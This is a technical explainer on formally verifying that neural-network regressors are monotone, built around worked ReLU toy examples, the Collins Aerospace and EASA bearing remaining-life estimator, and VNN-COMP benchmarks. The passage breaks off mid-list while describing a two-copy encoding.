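# Formal verification of monotonicity in neural network regressors

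## What monotonicity means for a regressor, and the three answers a verifier can give

A regressor is a model that outputs a number, such as a temperature or a count of hours. Many regressors are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable weights that engineers tune until the outputs match recorded data. A close match on the recorded data doesn't determine how the network behaves on inputs between those records. For those inputs, engineers often know in advance which way the output should move when an input changes. A monotonicity property makes this a requirement that the output never moves in the wrong direction when chosen inputs move in a stated direction.

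Formal verification of such a property means proving that a trained network satisfies it for every input in a stated range, or finding inputs that violate it. Running the network on samples can find violations but can't prove there are none, because some inputs always remain untested. Verifiers, the programs that attempt both tasks, reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

Bearing wear shows why the direction of a regressor's response matters. A bearing supports a rotating shaft and slowly wears out. Accelerometers on its housing measure the growing vibration, and a regressor uses the signal to estimate remaining useful life, the time left before failure. More wear should not raise that estimate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied such an estimator for bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*,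 its output informs maintenance decisions on the ground, where an estimate that rises as the bearing degrades could keep a worn part in service. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents an estimator of this kind as a test problem for verifiers, with monotonicity among its formal requirements.

Networks do not reliably learn monotonicity from data. In *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Constraint-Guided Learning with Limited Physical Knowledge*, a paper for a 2026 European conference on prognostics, Lemmens, Rombouts and colleagues trained networks on two sets of bearing tests. A network trained only to fit the data predicted a remaining life that rose and then fell in an arc, which is impossible for a real bearing. Penalising increases during training reduced these errors, but small arcs remained on one test bearing, because satisfying the constraint on the training data does not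 guarantee satisfying it on new data.

The same experiments show that a poorly chosen rule can make a network less accurate. Lemmens and colleagues tried one rule that predicted life falls with time and another that it falls as vibration energy rises. In their public dataset, vibration energy stays nearly flat until shortly before failure. On one bearing from that set, with life scaled to run from 1 to 0, the plain network had a typical error of 0.165. Training on constraints alone brought the error to 0.125 with the time rule and 0.526 with the energy rule. On the second dataset, where vibration grows gradually, a moderate penalty based on energy improved accuracy. A verifier checks only whether the network obeys a rule, so engineers have to judge whether the rule holds for real bearings.

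### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this field use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is off (output 0) for negative sums and passes positive sums through unchanged. A network of ReLUs therefore computes a continuous function of straight pieces, with kinks where units switch on or off. Two units and one input already show most of what can happen:

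f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − c·ReLU(x − t), for x between 0 and 2.

The requirement is that f never decreases as x grows. (Remaining life must instead never increase, but flipping the sign of the output converts one requirement into the other.) The first unit switches on at x = 1 and adds 2 to the slope. The second switches on at x = t and subtracts c from the slope. Three choices of c and t give three networks.

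| Network | c | t | Slope before 1 | Slope from 1 to t | Slope from t to 2 | f(t) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dipping | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow dip | 3 | 1.99 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.98 | 1.97 |

The rising network meets the requirement. The other two violate it, one over a quarter of the range and the other over a small part at the end.

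### Three ways to write the property

The most direct form compares pairs of inputs. For the small network it reads: f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x ≤ x′ in [0, 2]. With several inputs, one has to state which of them move. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, split the input into a chosen part x_α and a remainder x_rest, and require

f(x_α, x_rest) ≤ f(x′_α, x_rest) whenever x_α ≤ x′_α in every coordinate.

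The comparison is between two cases that differ only in the chosen inputs. Wurm (2026) uses the same form in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, but varies only one input. Monotonicity is a global property because it covers every ordered pair in the permitted input space.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, class monotonicity as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of one network to each other. A counterexample is therefore a pair of runs. Their printed formula constrains only the input being tested for monotonicity and lets the others differ between the two runs. Read literally, that would forbid the output from depending on any other input, so the version to use is the one that requires the other inputs to be equal in both runs.

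A second form replaces pairs by slopes. Liu and colleagues define

U = the minimum of ∂f/∂x_ℓ over all inputs x in the range and all chosen coordinates ℓ,

and for a differentiable f the property holds exactly when U ≥ 0. ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. At its kink a ReLU has slope 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) assigns it the whole interval [0, 1] there, a generalised derivative called the Clarke gradient. For monotonicity the kinks turn out to be harmless. It is enough to look at the slope on each straight piece, as *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) does: the method visits every region on which the network is linear and reads off the sign of the relevant coefficient. Because the function is continuous, it has no jumps at the borders, and non-negative slopes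 on all the pieces add up to a function that never falls. The rising network has slopes 0, 2 and 1, and that settles the matter.

The third form, a reference-point property, fixes one input x₀ and requires f(x′) ≥ f(x₀) for all permitted x′ ≥ x₀. Liu and colleagues define a version that compares x with lower inputs instead, which they call individual monotonicity. A network has it at x if no input with lower values of the chosen features, and the same values elsewhere, gets a higher output.

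The reference-point form is attractive in practice because f(x₀) is a known number. A verifier only has to compare one network's output with a constant, which is the kind of query that existing tools handle best. The pairwise form needs a two-copy encoding, which puts two copies of the network in one query and ties their inputs together with linear constraints. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the yearly competition's standard property language could not express several applications of one network, which this encoding requires. The second version, released in 2026, can handle multiple networks. Before that release, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) used the reference-point form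 for bearing life, replacing global properties with local ones at the points of a test dataset.

### Valid, invalid and unknown

A query consists of one property, one network and one time limit, and a verifier answers it with one of three verdicts. *Valid* means the verifier has proved the property for every input in the stated range. *Invalid* means it has found a counterexample, a concrete input or pair of inputs at which the network violates the property. *Unknown* means it has done neither, because its method was too coarse or it ran out of time.

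Many tools print "unsat" for valid and "sat" for invalid because they search for counterexamples. In the competition, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a specification describes those counterexamples. For the small network, it would list the constraints 0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 2 and f(x) > f(x′), and the tool would search for numbers that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the constraints are unsatisfiable and the property is valid. The dipping network gives "sat", with x = 1.5 and x′ = 2 as a witness. The inequality f(x) > f(x′) has to be strict because, with ≥, the flat stretch of the rising network between 0 and 1 would produce many false counterexamples.

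A verifier is sound if it never calls a property valid when it is not. It is complete if it would decide every query in the class it handles, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown" however long it runs. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes how the computed bounds can be too loose to prove a true property, which leaves the tool in a "don't know" state.

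Papers differ on whether a sound verifier may report a violation that does not exist. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, applies soundness only to the verdict that a property holds, and counts a false violation as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound algorithm to produce genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. The difference matters much less if a verifier must support each reported violation with an input that anyone can run.

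When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the one that reports a violation must prove it. For the 2026 edition, the organisers made the test stricter by re-running each submitted input in a fixed software environment and checking it against the original specification with no tolerance. If the input is legal but the re-computed output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a rival that returned "unsat". The scoring discourages guessing, because a correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

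Rounding can also undermine proofs. Verifiers mostly analyze a network using exact real numbers or a full-precision model, but the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic on particular hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this gap to make every sound verifier its authors knew of return wrong verdicts about deployed networks. A valid verdict applies to the mathematical model, and to the deployed network only as far as the two agree.

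Complete verification of monotonicity is computationally hard. Wurm proves that checking the pairwise form for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A violating pair is quick to confirm once found, but an algorithm that decided every network in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which is an open question. From any logical formula of a standard type, Wurm builds a ReLU network g(z) that is 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula and reaches 1 somewhere if one does. He then adds an input s between 0 and 1 and takes ReLU(g(z) − s) as the output. As s grows, this output falls wherever g(z) is positive and stays at 0 wherever g(z) is 0. The new network is therefore non-decreasing in s exactly when the formula has no solution, so a complete monotonicity checker could also decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

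This is a worst-case result, and many trained networks are much easier to verify. The problem is harder still for networks with smooth, S-shaped (sigmoid) units, where it is at least as hard as deciding whether statements involving polynomials hold for all real numbers. In Wurm's view, this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness.

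### How a valid property comes back unknown

We can tell that the rising network is monotone by checking its three slopes. A large network has too many pieces to list, so verifiers compute bounds instead. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes a way to bound slopes with little computation. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1. The method propagates intervals for these slopes backwards through the network to get an interval for the slope of the output.

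Over the whole range [0, 2], either unit of the rising network could be on or off, so the method gives each the interval [0, 1]. The first unit contributes 2 times that interval, or [0, 2], and the second contributes −1 times it, or [−1, 0]. The sum is [−1, 2]. Because this interval includes negative values, the method hasn't proved monotonicity, and because it hasn't found a violating input either, the verdict is unknown.

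The true slopes run from 0 to 2. A slope of −1 is impossible because it would require the first unit to be off (x < 1) while the second is on (x > 1.5). The calculation bounded each unit separately, so it ignored the fact that both depend on the same x. The dipping network, handled in the same way, gets the interval [−3, 2] and is also reported as unknown, so this verdict doesn't indicate whether a network is monotone.

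A sharper calculation accounts for some of the dependence between the units. Liu and colleagues formulate the search for the smallest slope as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and linear inequalities tie z to x. For the rising network, the program minimises 2z₁ − z₂. The exact minimum is 0, which proves the property.

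Solving such a program exactly can take too long when it has many whole-number variables (Liu and colleagues give 1,000 as an impractical number). A solver that stops early still has a lower bound on the answer, and a bound of zero or more is enough to prove monotonicity. One standard way to get a lower bound is to solve a relaxation, a looser problem that is easier to compute. In this case, the relaxation lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. For the rising network, the relaxed minimum is −2/3, at x = 1, where the first unit can count as fully off and the loosened inequalities let the second count as two-thirds on. This bound is better than −1 but still negative, so the verdict is still unknown.

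Splitting the range does better than either. Cut [0, 2] at x = 1 and bound the two halves separately:

- On [0, 1] both units are off, and the slope is 0.
- On [1, 2] the first unit is on and contributes exactly 2. The second is still undecided and contributes [−1, 0]. The sum is [1, 2].

Neither interval reaches below zero, so the property is valid. We can show this without finding where the second unit switches on, because a slope of 2 is larger than anything that unit can subtract. Repeated splitting with bounds on each part is called branch and bound, and many complete verifiers use it.

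On the dipping network, the same cut bounds the slope on the right half to [−1, 2], which is inconclusive. A second cut at 1.5 isolates a part where both units are on and the slope is exactly −1. Any two distinct points in that part form a counterexample.

### What a reference-point check leaves out

The dipping network passes a monotonicity check made only from the reference point x₀ = 1, where its output is 0. As x grows from 1 to 2, f rises to 1 and then falls to 0.5, so it never drops below f(1). A verifier is therefore right to return valid for this check, even though f(1.5) = 1 and f(2) = 0.5 violate the global property. The check misses this violation because it compares later outputs only with f(1), not with each other.

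How many violations a check misses depends on where the reference points lie. The dipping network passes from any x₀ up to 1.25, because f(x₀) is at most 0.5 and the output never falls below that level at larger inputs. It fails from any x₀ strictly between 1.25 and 2. A test set whose points all lie below 1.25 would therefore yield only valid verdicts, even though the network is wrong over the last quarter of its input range. Checks limited to smaller shifts miss more violations. If the property permits shifts of at most 0.3, only reference points above 1.4 fail, since f(1.4) and f(1.7) are both 0.8. The result also depends on the direction of the check. At x₀ = 1.4, a check against all larger inputs fails, while the downward check of Liu and colleagues passes because every smaller input has an output no higher than 0.8.

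If the property held at every reference point in the range, the global property would follow, even if only very small shifts were permitted, because any move from x to x′ can be split into short steps and the output does not fall on any of them. This argument does not work for a finite list of test points, because each proof covers infinitely many shifts but only from its own starting point.

When a regressor has several inputs, checking a reference point by moving one feature at a time can miss violations, because the reference-point property also allows the chosen features to move together. Liu and colleagues found such a case on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending in which 4 of the 13 features should act monotonically. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with a penalty against violations and plotted its output around one person's record, one feature at a time. Every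 plot looked monotone, but lowering features together led to an input with a higher score, which violates monotonicity.

### Thin violations and random testing

Falsification is an alternative that takes little compute. The tester runs the network on many inputs and looks for a violation of monotonicity. This quickly finds one in the dipping network, where a quarter of all inputs have a negative slope. The narrow-dip network has a negative slope only between 1.99 and 2, which is 0.5% of the range. A tester who draws 100 inputs uniformly at random and computes the slope at each misses the violation with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 598 samples, and the tester can't calculate that number without knowing the width of the dip beforehand.

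Sampling pairs of inputs is much less likely to find the violation than sampling slopes. A random pair exposes the narrow dip only if the larger input falls in the last 0.01 of the range and the smaller one is close enough to the peak at 1.99 to have a higher output. About one pair in 27,000 meets both conditions, so 100 random pairs find the violation with a probability of roughly 0.4%, compared with 39% for 100 slope samples.

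Sampling is still a useful first step, because finding a counterexample ends the query immediately. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, say that it first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

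The width of the dip makes no difference to a method that splits where units switch. Cuts at x = 1 and x = 1.99 isolate the falling piece of the narrow-dip network as quickly as cuts at 1 and 1.5 do for the dipping network. A method that halves intervals of the input, however, needs eight successive halvings before one of the intervals fits entirely inside the narrow dip, compared with two for the dipping network.

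## The aircraft bearing-life estimator: a proof attempt combined with a search for counterexamples

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, a 2023 conference paper by engineers at Collins Aerospace, combines sampling with bounds to check the monotonicity of a bearing-life estimator. Sampling can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. Bounds can prove the property even when they are loose, but a failed proof with loose bounds doesn't mean that the property is false. The same application is the practical demonstration in ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), the report that Collins and EASA published in April 2023.

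### Why a regulator took an interest in proofs

Aviation authorities approve conventional software partly on evidence that every piece of code traces back to a written requirement and that the tests exercise all of the code. Both kinds of evidence are nearly worthless for neural networks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) adds that such coverage can't reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

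EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. ForMuLA examined how far formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving statements about software, could supply that evidence. According to EASA, the project surveyed the available techniques and their limits, then selected those that could serve as means of compliance, the agreed ways of showing a regulator that a product meets an objective. ForMuLA recommends no particular tool. In Cofer's outline, the practical demonstration began with statistical checks of data quality, went on to stability, robustness and monotonicity, and ended with an assessment of how well the methods scale.

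Collins's benchmark description for *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) mentions using the estimate for maintenance on the ground and to inform pilots in flight about the health of components.

### The network and its requirements

The estimator is a convolutional neural network. Its input is a table of recent values, with a row for each of several condition indicators and a column for each time step. Condition indicators are numbers that engineers compute from sensor signals to track the health of a part. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights along the time steps and computes a weighted sum at each position, so it can detect a pattern such as a steady climb anywhere in the time window. Later layers combine these sums into a single estimate of remaining life.

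In principle, convolutions add little difficulty to verification. A convolution is a linear operation, so a verifier can treat it as a large ordinary layer in which many weights are equal or zero. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs between the layers and from the number of inputs, since every indicator contributes one input per time step.

Kirov and colleagues formalised two kinds of requirement, stability and monotonicity. Stability here means that a small disturbance of the input must not cause a large change in the output, and is unrelated to the control-theory term. Cofer distinguishes it from robustness, his term for behaviour near the boundary of the conditions the system was designed for. The competition description uses "robustness" for a property around a given point, which is closer to what Cofer calls stability.

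The abstract of the study mentions linear constraints around test points without printing the formulas. Linear constraints of this kind leave little choice of form. Write x₀ for a window from the test set and f for the predicted life. A stability property then takes a form such as

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε for every x within δ of x₀ in each perturbed input,

and a monotonicity property takes the form

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) for every x with x₀ ≤ x ≤ x₀ + s in the chosen indicators and x = x₀ elsewhere.

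The second formula assumes that the indicators grow with wear. In the competition version of the problem, the monotonic shifts are between 5% and 20% away from the given point.

Neither requirement implies the other. Suppose ε is 5 hours. An estimate that rises by 1 hour when vibration grows passes the stability check but fails the monotonicity check. An estimate that drops from 500 hours to 50 after a 1% rise in vibration passes the monotonicity check but fails the stability check.

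Kirov and colleagues use "monotonicity" both for how predicted life responds to an indicator and for how the indicator itself changes over the time window. The distinction affects which counterexamples deserve attention. Suppose an indicator has the values 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45 at three successive steps, and each value can rise independently by up to 20%. The permitted windows then include 0.48, 0.42, 0.45, which falls and partly recovers. If wear can only increase this indicator, no real bearing produces that window. A violation found there would refute the formula but might not matter to a maintenance engineer.

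Extra constraints that force the values to rise from step to step would exclude such windows. These constraints are also linear, but they link inputs to one another, so a method that stores only a separate lower and upper limit for each input cannot use them.

### From a global requirement to the points of a test set

The underlying requirement is global, because predicted life should respond correctly to wear in any window the system may meet. Kirov and colleagues checked it only at the points of the test dataset, which they call representative. They left part of the justification for this reduction to future work, namely empirical evidence that it is feasible and analytical bounds on the approximation.

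If every local property were proved valid, then for each recorded window, no permitted increase in the chosen indicators would raise the predicted life above its value at that window. Any claim about windows outside the test set would need a further argument, and there are at least two candidates.

One is geometric. Let L be a proven limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Take any pair x ≤ x′ and a test point p at distance r from x. Apply to p the same shift that leads from x to x′, call the result p′, and suppose the shift is one that the local property at p permits. Then

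f(x′) ≤ f(p′) + Lr ≤ f(p) + Lr ≤ f(x) + 2Lr.

The outer steps use the limit L and the middle step uses the valid verdict at p, so global monotonicity holds up to an error of 2Lr.

The dipping network from the previous section, whose output should rise, shows how loose such a bound can be. Its slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, and it passes the reference-point check at 1.25. For the pair 1.5 and 2, the first input is 0.25 from that reference point, so the bound allows a fall of up to 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1, while the output falls by 0.5.

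Making r small everywhere takes an enormous number of points when there are many inputs. If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, having a test point within 0.05 of every possible point in each coordinate takes 10 points for one input, 1,000 for three and 10²⁰ for twenty. No dataset of bearing windows could cover its input space this densely. But real windows may occupy only a thin part of that space, because successive values of an indicator depend on one another. Cofer's proposed tools for trustworthy machine learning include a method that computes this thin part and tests along it, and a gradient analysis that bounds the outputs between training points. Together, these two tools would supply an r and an L for the inequality above.

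The other candidate argument is statistical. If engineers drew 300 test windows independently from the conditions in which the estimator will operate, and all 300 local properties were valid, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the property fails at no more than about 1% of such windows. The weak point is independence, because windows recorded from one bearing as it wears out closely resemble each other, so 300 windows from six bearings carry much less information than 300 windows from 300 bearings. The conclusion also applies only to the local property at a new window, with the same limit on the size of the shift. Engineers would have to count unknown verdicts as possible failures.

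### Abstract interpretation with three kinds of set

The proof attempt in the two-step method uses abstract interpretation. The verifier describes the whole set of permitted inputs in a simplified form and passes that description through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the description must contain every value the real network could produce, but it may also contain others. If this enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the real outputs do too, and the property holds. If the enlarged set includes outputs that violate the property, the real network may or may not produce them, so the verifier has no proof.

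A small network shows what the choice of description changes:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2), for x between 0 and 2.

The property to prove is f(x) ≥ f(0) = 0, a reference-point property for an output that should rise. The true function rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 2, so the property holds.

The simplest description uses intervals, which give each quantity a lower and an upper limit. Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) equals x, and the first term lies in [0, 4]. The sum 2x − 2 lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting gives [0 − 2, 4 − 0] = [−2, 4]. The lower limit is negative, so this does not give a proof. As in the earlier slope calculation, the intervals ignore that both terms depend on the same x.

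A zonotope keeps part of this connection. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that run from −1 to 1. Here x = 1 + e₁, and 2x − 2 = 2e₁. Linear layers pass through exactly, because they only add and scale these multiples. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is the difficulty, since its graph has a kink and a zonotope needs straight edges. A standard solution encloses the graph between two parallel lines. When the input z runs from l below zero to u above zero, the upper line is

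ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2 the right-hand side is (z + 2)/2, and substituting z = 2x − 2 turns it into x. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the kink, which gives x − 1. The verifier now has x − 1 ≤ ReLU(2x − 2) ≤ x, and therefore

f(x) ≥ 2x − x = x ≥ 0.

The property is valid, and the computed output range is [0, 3].

Star sets are more precise still. A star set also writes quantities in terms of shared variables, but it allows any linear constraints on those variables. The verifier can replace the sloping lower line with two constraints that a ReLU always satisfies, that its output is at least 0 and at least its input. The enclosure becomes a triangle, and the output range shrinks to [0, 2], the exact range. However, the verifier has to solve a linear program to compute a range from a star set, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum. Star sets can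 also include constraints between inputs, such as the requirement that an indicator rise from one time step to the next.

| Description | What the verifier retains about y = ReLU(2x − 2) | Computed range of f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | [−2, 4] | no proof |
| Zonotope | x − 1 ≤ y ≤ x | [0, 3] | valid |
| Star set | y ≥ 0, y ≥ 2x − 2, y ≤ x | [0, 2] | valid |

The proofs in this example succeed with zero margin, which is typical of monotonicity. When the permitted shifts include zero, the difference f(x) − f(x₀) is zero at x₀, so even an exact calculation can't give a lower bound above zero. If the bound is at all loose at that point, the proof fails. In this example the upper line happens to touch the ReLU at the reference point, x = 0, but with many inputs and layers it usually passes above the ReLU there. A stability property is less affected because it includes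 a tolerance ε. Engineers could add a similar margin to a monotonicity property by allowing a tiny movement in the wrong direction, or by starting the range of shifts slightly away from zero.

### Falsification, and how the two results combine

Simulation-based falsification applies the sampling described earlier to individual windows. In each run, it picks a permitted shift, computes the output, and compares it with f(x₀).

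In their abstract, Kirov and colleagues list abstract interpretation before falsification and say they combine the two to improve completeness and scalability. Presumably, they use falsification on the properties that the proof attempt leaves open.

| Abstract interpretation | Simulation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| proof | not needed | valid |
| no proof | violating input found | invalid |
| no proof | no violating input found | unknown |

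Two variations on the small network produce the other two verdicts. Increase the weight on the second unit from 1 to 2.5:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(2x − 2).

The star-set calculation now gives a lower limit of −1, so there is no proof. The true output falls below zero once x passes 5/3, which is the last sixth of the range. Twenty uniformly random inputs have about a 2.6% chance of all missing that part. A search that tries the ends of the range first immediately finds the violation at x = 2, so the verdict is "invalid".

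Now add a third unit that pulls the output back up:

h(x) = g(x) + 6·ReLU(x − 1.5).

This function rises to 2 at x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and climbs back to 2. It never drops below h(0) = 0, so the reference-point property is true. However, the star-set calculation gives a lower limit of −0.75, because at x = 1.5 it allows the second unit an output of 1.5 where the true output is 1. The proof attempt fails and sampling has no violation to find, so the verdict stays unknown however long the two steps run. Cutting the range at x = 1 would prove the property, since the second unit is then off in the left half and on in the right, and the lower limits become 0 and 0.5. Combining the proof attempt with sampling therefore answers more queries than either step alone, but the method is still incomplete.

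The table of verdicts has no row for a proof together with a violating input, because the two can't occur together if both steps are correct. If they do, either the verifier has a bug or rounding has made the network that ran differ from the one analysed. The developers of ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, use such contradictions as a self-test. According to their description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the tool compares sampled runs with the bounds it computed to detect unsound results.

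Reversing the order of the steps would change the running time but not the verdicts, provided each step has its own time allowance. Suppose a proof attempt takes time A and succeeds on a fraction p of the properties, and a simulation takes time S and refutes a fraction q. The average time per property is A + (1 − p)S when the proof attempt comes first, and S + (1 − q)A when the simulation does. Starting with the proof attempt is faster when p/A exceeds q/S, meaning that it settles more properties per second. This tends to be the case for a well-trained estimator with few violations, while starting with simulation tends to be faster if the estimator is poorly trained or the verifier is slow.

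Combining methods has also helped other aircraft engineers. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who cite ForMuLA as a concrete example of formal methods in aviation, ran empirical and formal checks in sequence on a different regression network and reported a shorter run time.

### What the study reports

In the abstract of the Collins study, Kirov and colleagues say that they used "a state-of-the-art tool for neural network verification" and that numerical results confirm the applicability of the approach. The abstract does not name the tool or give the number of properties, the counts of valid, invalid and unknown verdicts, or the run times. The reference list includes two well-known verifiers, NNV, which works with star sets, and Marabou, a complete solver that Collins engineers also applied to a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Abstract interpretation fits NNV better than Marabou, but the reference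 list alone doesn't settle which tool produced the results.

Without the counts, "applicability" is hard to assess, because it could describe a method that proves 95% of its properties or one that proves 40% and leaves the rest unknown. The need for a second step suggests that abstract interpretation alone left some properties undecided. A maintenance engineer would need to know how many of those the simulations then refuted, since a refuted property points to a defect in the estimator.

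EASA is more direct about the limits in ForMuLA's public summary. It reports that the demonstrations gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can support verification, but that the scalability and applicability of the tools need further development before use on machine-learning applications. It singles out models with high-dimensional inputs for further research. A window of several indicators over many time steps is itself fairly high-dimensional, though small compared with a camera image.

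Kirov and Rollini released trained models, example properties, test datasets and the procedures that generate the properties. The networks and properties are in standard formats, so other teams can use their own verifiers to produce the missing counts for the public models. Those models may differ from the network in the original study.

### The aviation standard and later Collins work

ForMuLA contributed to a larger European project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA has published the final report, which covers topics including how representative data is and guarantees of generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training set. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several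 emerging techniques that authorities are still exploring as acceptable evidence.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) is writing ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote at the 2026 DATE conference on electronic design, Kirov described the standard as still under development and expected formal methods to play a large role in safety assurance. Cofer called it AS6983 in slides from 2023. SAE uses AS for aerospace standards and ARP for recommended practices.

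The process Cofer outlined for the document separates the trained model from the inference model, which runs in the aircraft. Engineers verify generalisation, stability and robustness on the trained model, then show that the implementation preserves its properties. A monotonicity proof would apply to the trained model, so its value depends on that second step. Such a proof often has no margin at the reference point, so small rounding differences in the aircraft's computer could slightly violate the exact inequality. An error of a few seconds in predicted life would be harmless, but the property as written would be false unless it included a tolerance.

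Regulators are starting with functions whose failure would have limited effects. Aviation software is graded by development assurance level, with A for the most critical functions. EASA will initially exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed with Collins on a means of compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, which covers failures with minor effects, and the pilot chooses the altitude.

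In 2023, Cofer proposed a more ambitious route that would allow even level A for networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, if the developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour. They could do this with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. He judged that complex networks could not yet meet these objectives.

A later Collins method applies to such simple networks and avoids the reduction to test points. The method, described in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025), divides the whole input space into regions. For each region, an abstract interpretation solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data and splits the region into smaller ones, with rules that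 keep the amount of new data low. Clavière reports successfully verifying a neural-network avionics function.

Clavière's work limits a network's error, which also constrains monotonicity. If the network approximates a monotone function with an error of at most ε throughout the input space, then for any ordered pair of inputs, its output can move in the wrong direction by at most 2ε, since each of the two outputs is off by at most ε. This holds even for pairs far from any recorded data, which is the kind of guarantee the bearing study left to future work. However, the method is designed for low-dimensional, bounded input spaces, and the number of regions it divides them into can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A bearing-life estimator that reads a whole window of indicators has far more inputs than the method can readily handle.

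## Competition benchmarks: how complete verifiers handle bearing-life and database networks

The Collins study does not report verdict counts, but they are available for the public versions of its networks. Collins entered three bearing-life networks in VNN-COMP in 2022, and later editions have kept them as a benchmark. Another benchmark, NN4Sys, contains networks for databases and video streaming. Its monotonicity properties compare two inputs, neither of which has to be a recorded point. In 2025, six of the seven tools decided every bearing-life query, but only one decided every NN4Sys query.

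### The two benchmarks

The bearing benchmark is called Collins-RUL-CNN, where RUL stands for "remaining useful life" and CNN for "convolutional neural network". Its three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and between 400 and 800 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce Collins's description of the three types of properties, which are monotonicity, robustness and "if-then" properties. A script generates the monotonicity and robustness properties around windows picked at random from a test set. The monotonicity properties shift inputs by 5% to 20%, and the robustness properties disturb between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. The if-then properties have no reference window and require the predicted life to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

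The robustness queries vary at most 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs and hold the rest constant. The verifier therefore searches at most 16 dimensions, which makes the queries easier than they would be if every input varied.

NN4Sys comes from the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN and collaborators at Northeastern University. It covers three tasks:

- A learned index predicts where a record lies in a sorted table.
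- A cardinality estimator predicts how many records a database query will return, which helps the database choose an efficient way to run it.
- An adaptive-bitrate network chooses the quality of a video stream.

The 2025 edition had twelve networks: two for indexes, four for cardinality and six for bitrate. They have up to 37 million weights and up to 308 inputs, and some contain sigmoid units as well as ReLUs.

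Widening the range of a database query can't reduce its cardinality, the number of records it returns. For example, a search for customers aged 20 to 40 includes everyone found by a search for ages 20 to 30. The benchmark requires the cardinality and bitrate networks to give the larger output for the larger of two inputs, and also limits their prediction error. It only limits the error for the index networks, even though a record's position in a sorted table can't fall as its key grows.

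### Turning a pair of inputs into one query

The property language that the competition used until 2025 gave each input a lower and an upper limit. Limits of this kind can't express x ≤ x′ unless the two ranges don't overlap. Boetius and Leue solve this by building the ordering into the network itself. For one input that should raise the output, their two-copy encoding works as follows:

1. The query has two free values, a and b, for the input under test, and one set of values r for all the other inputs.
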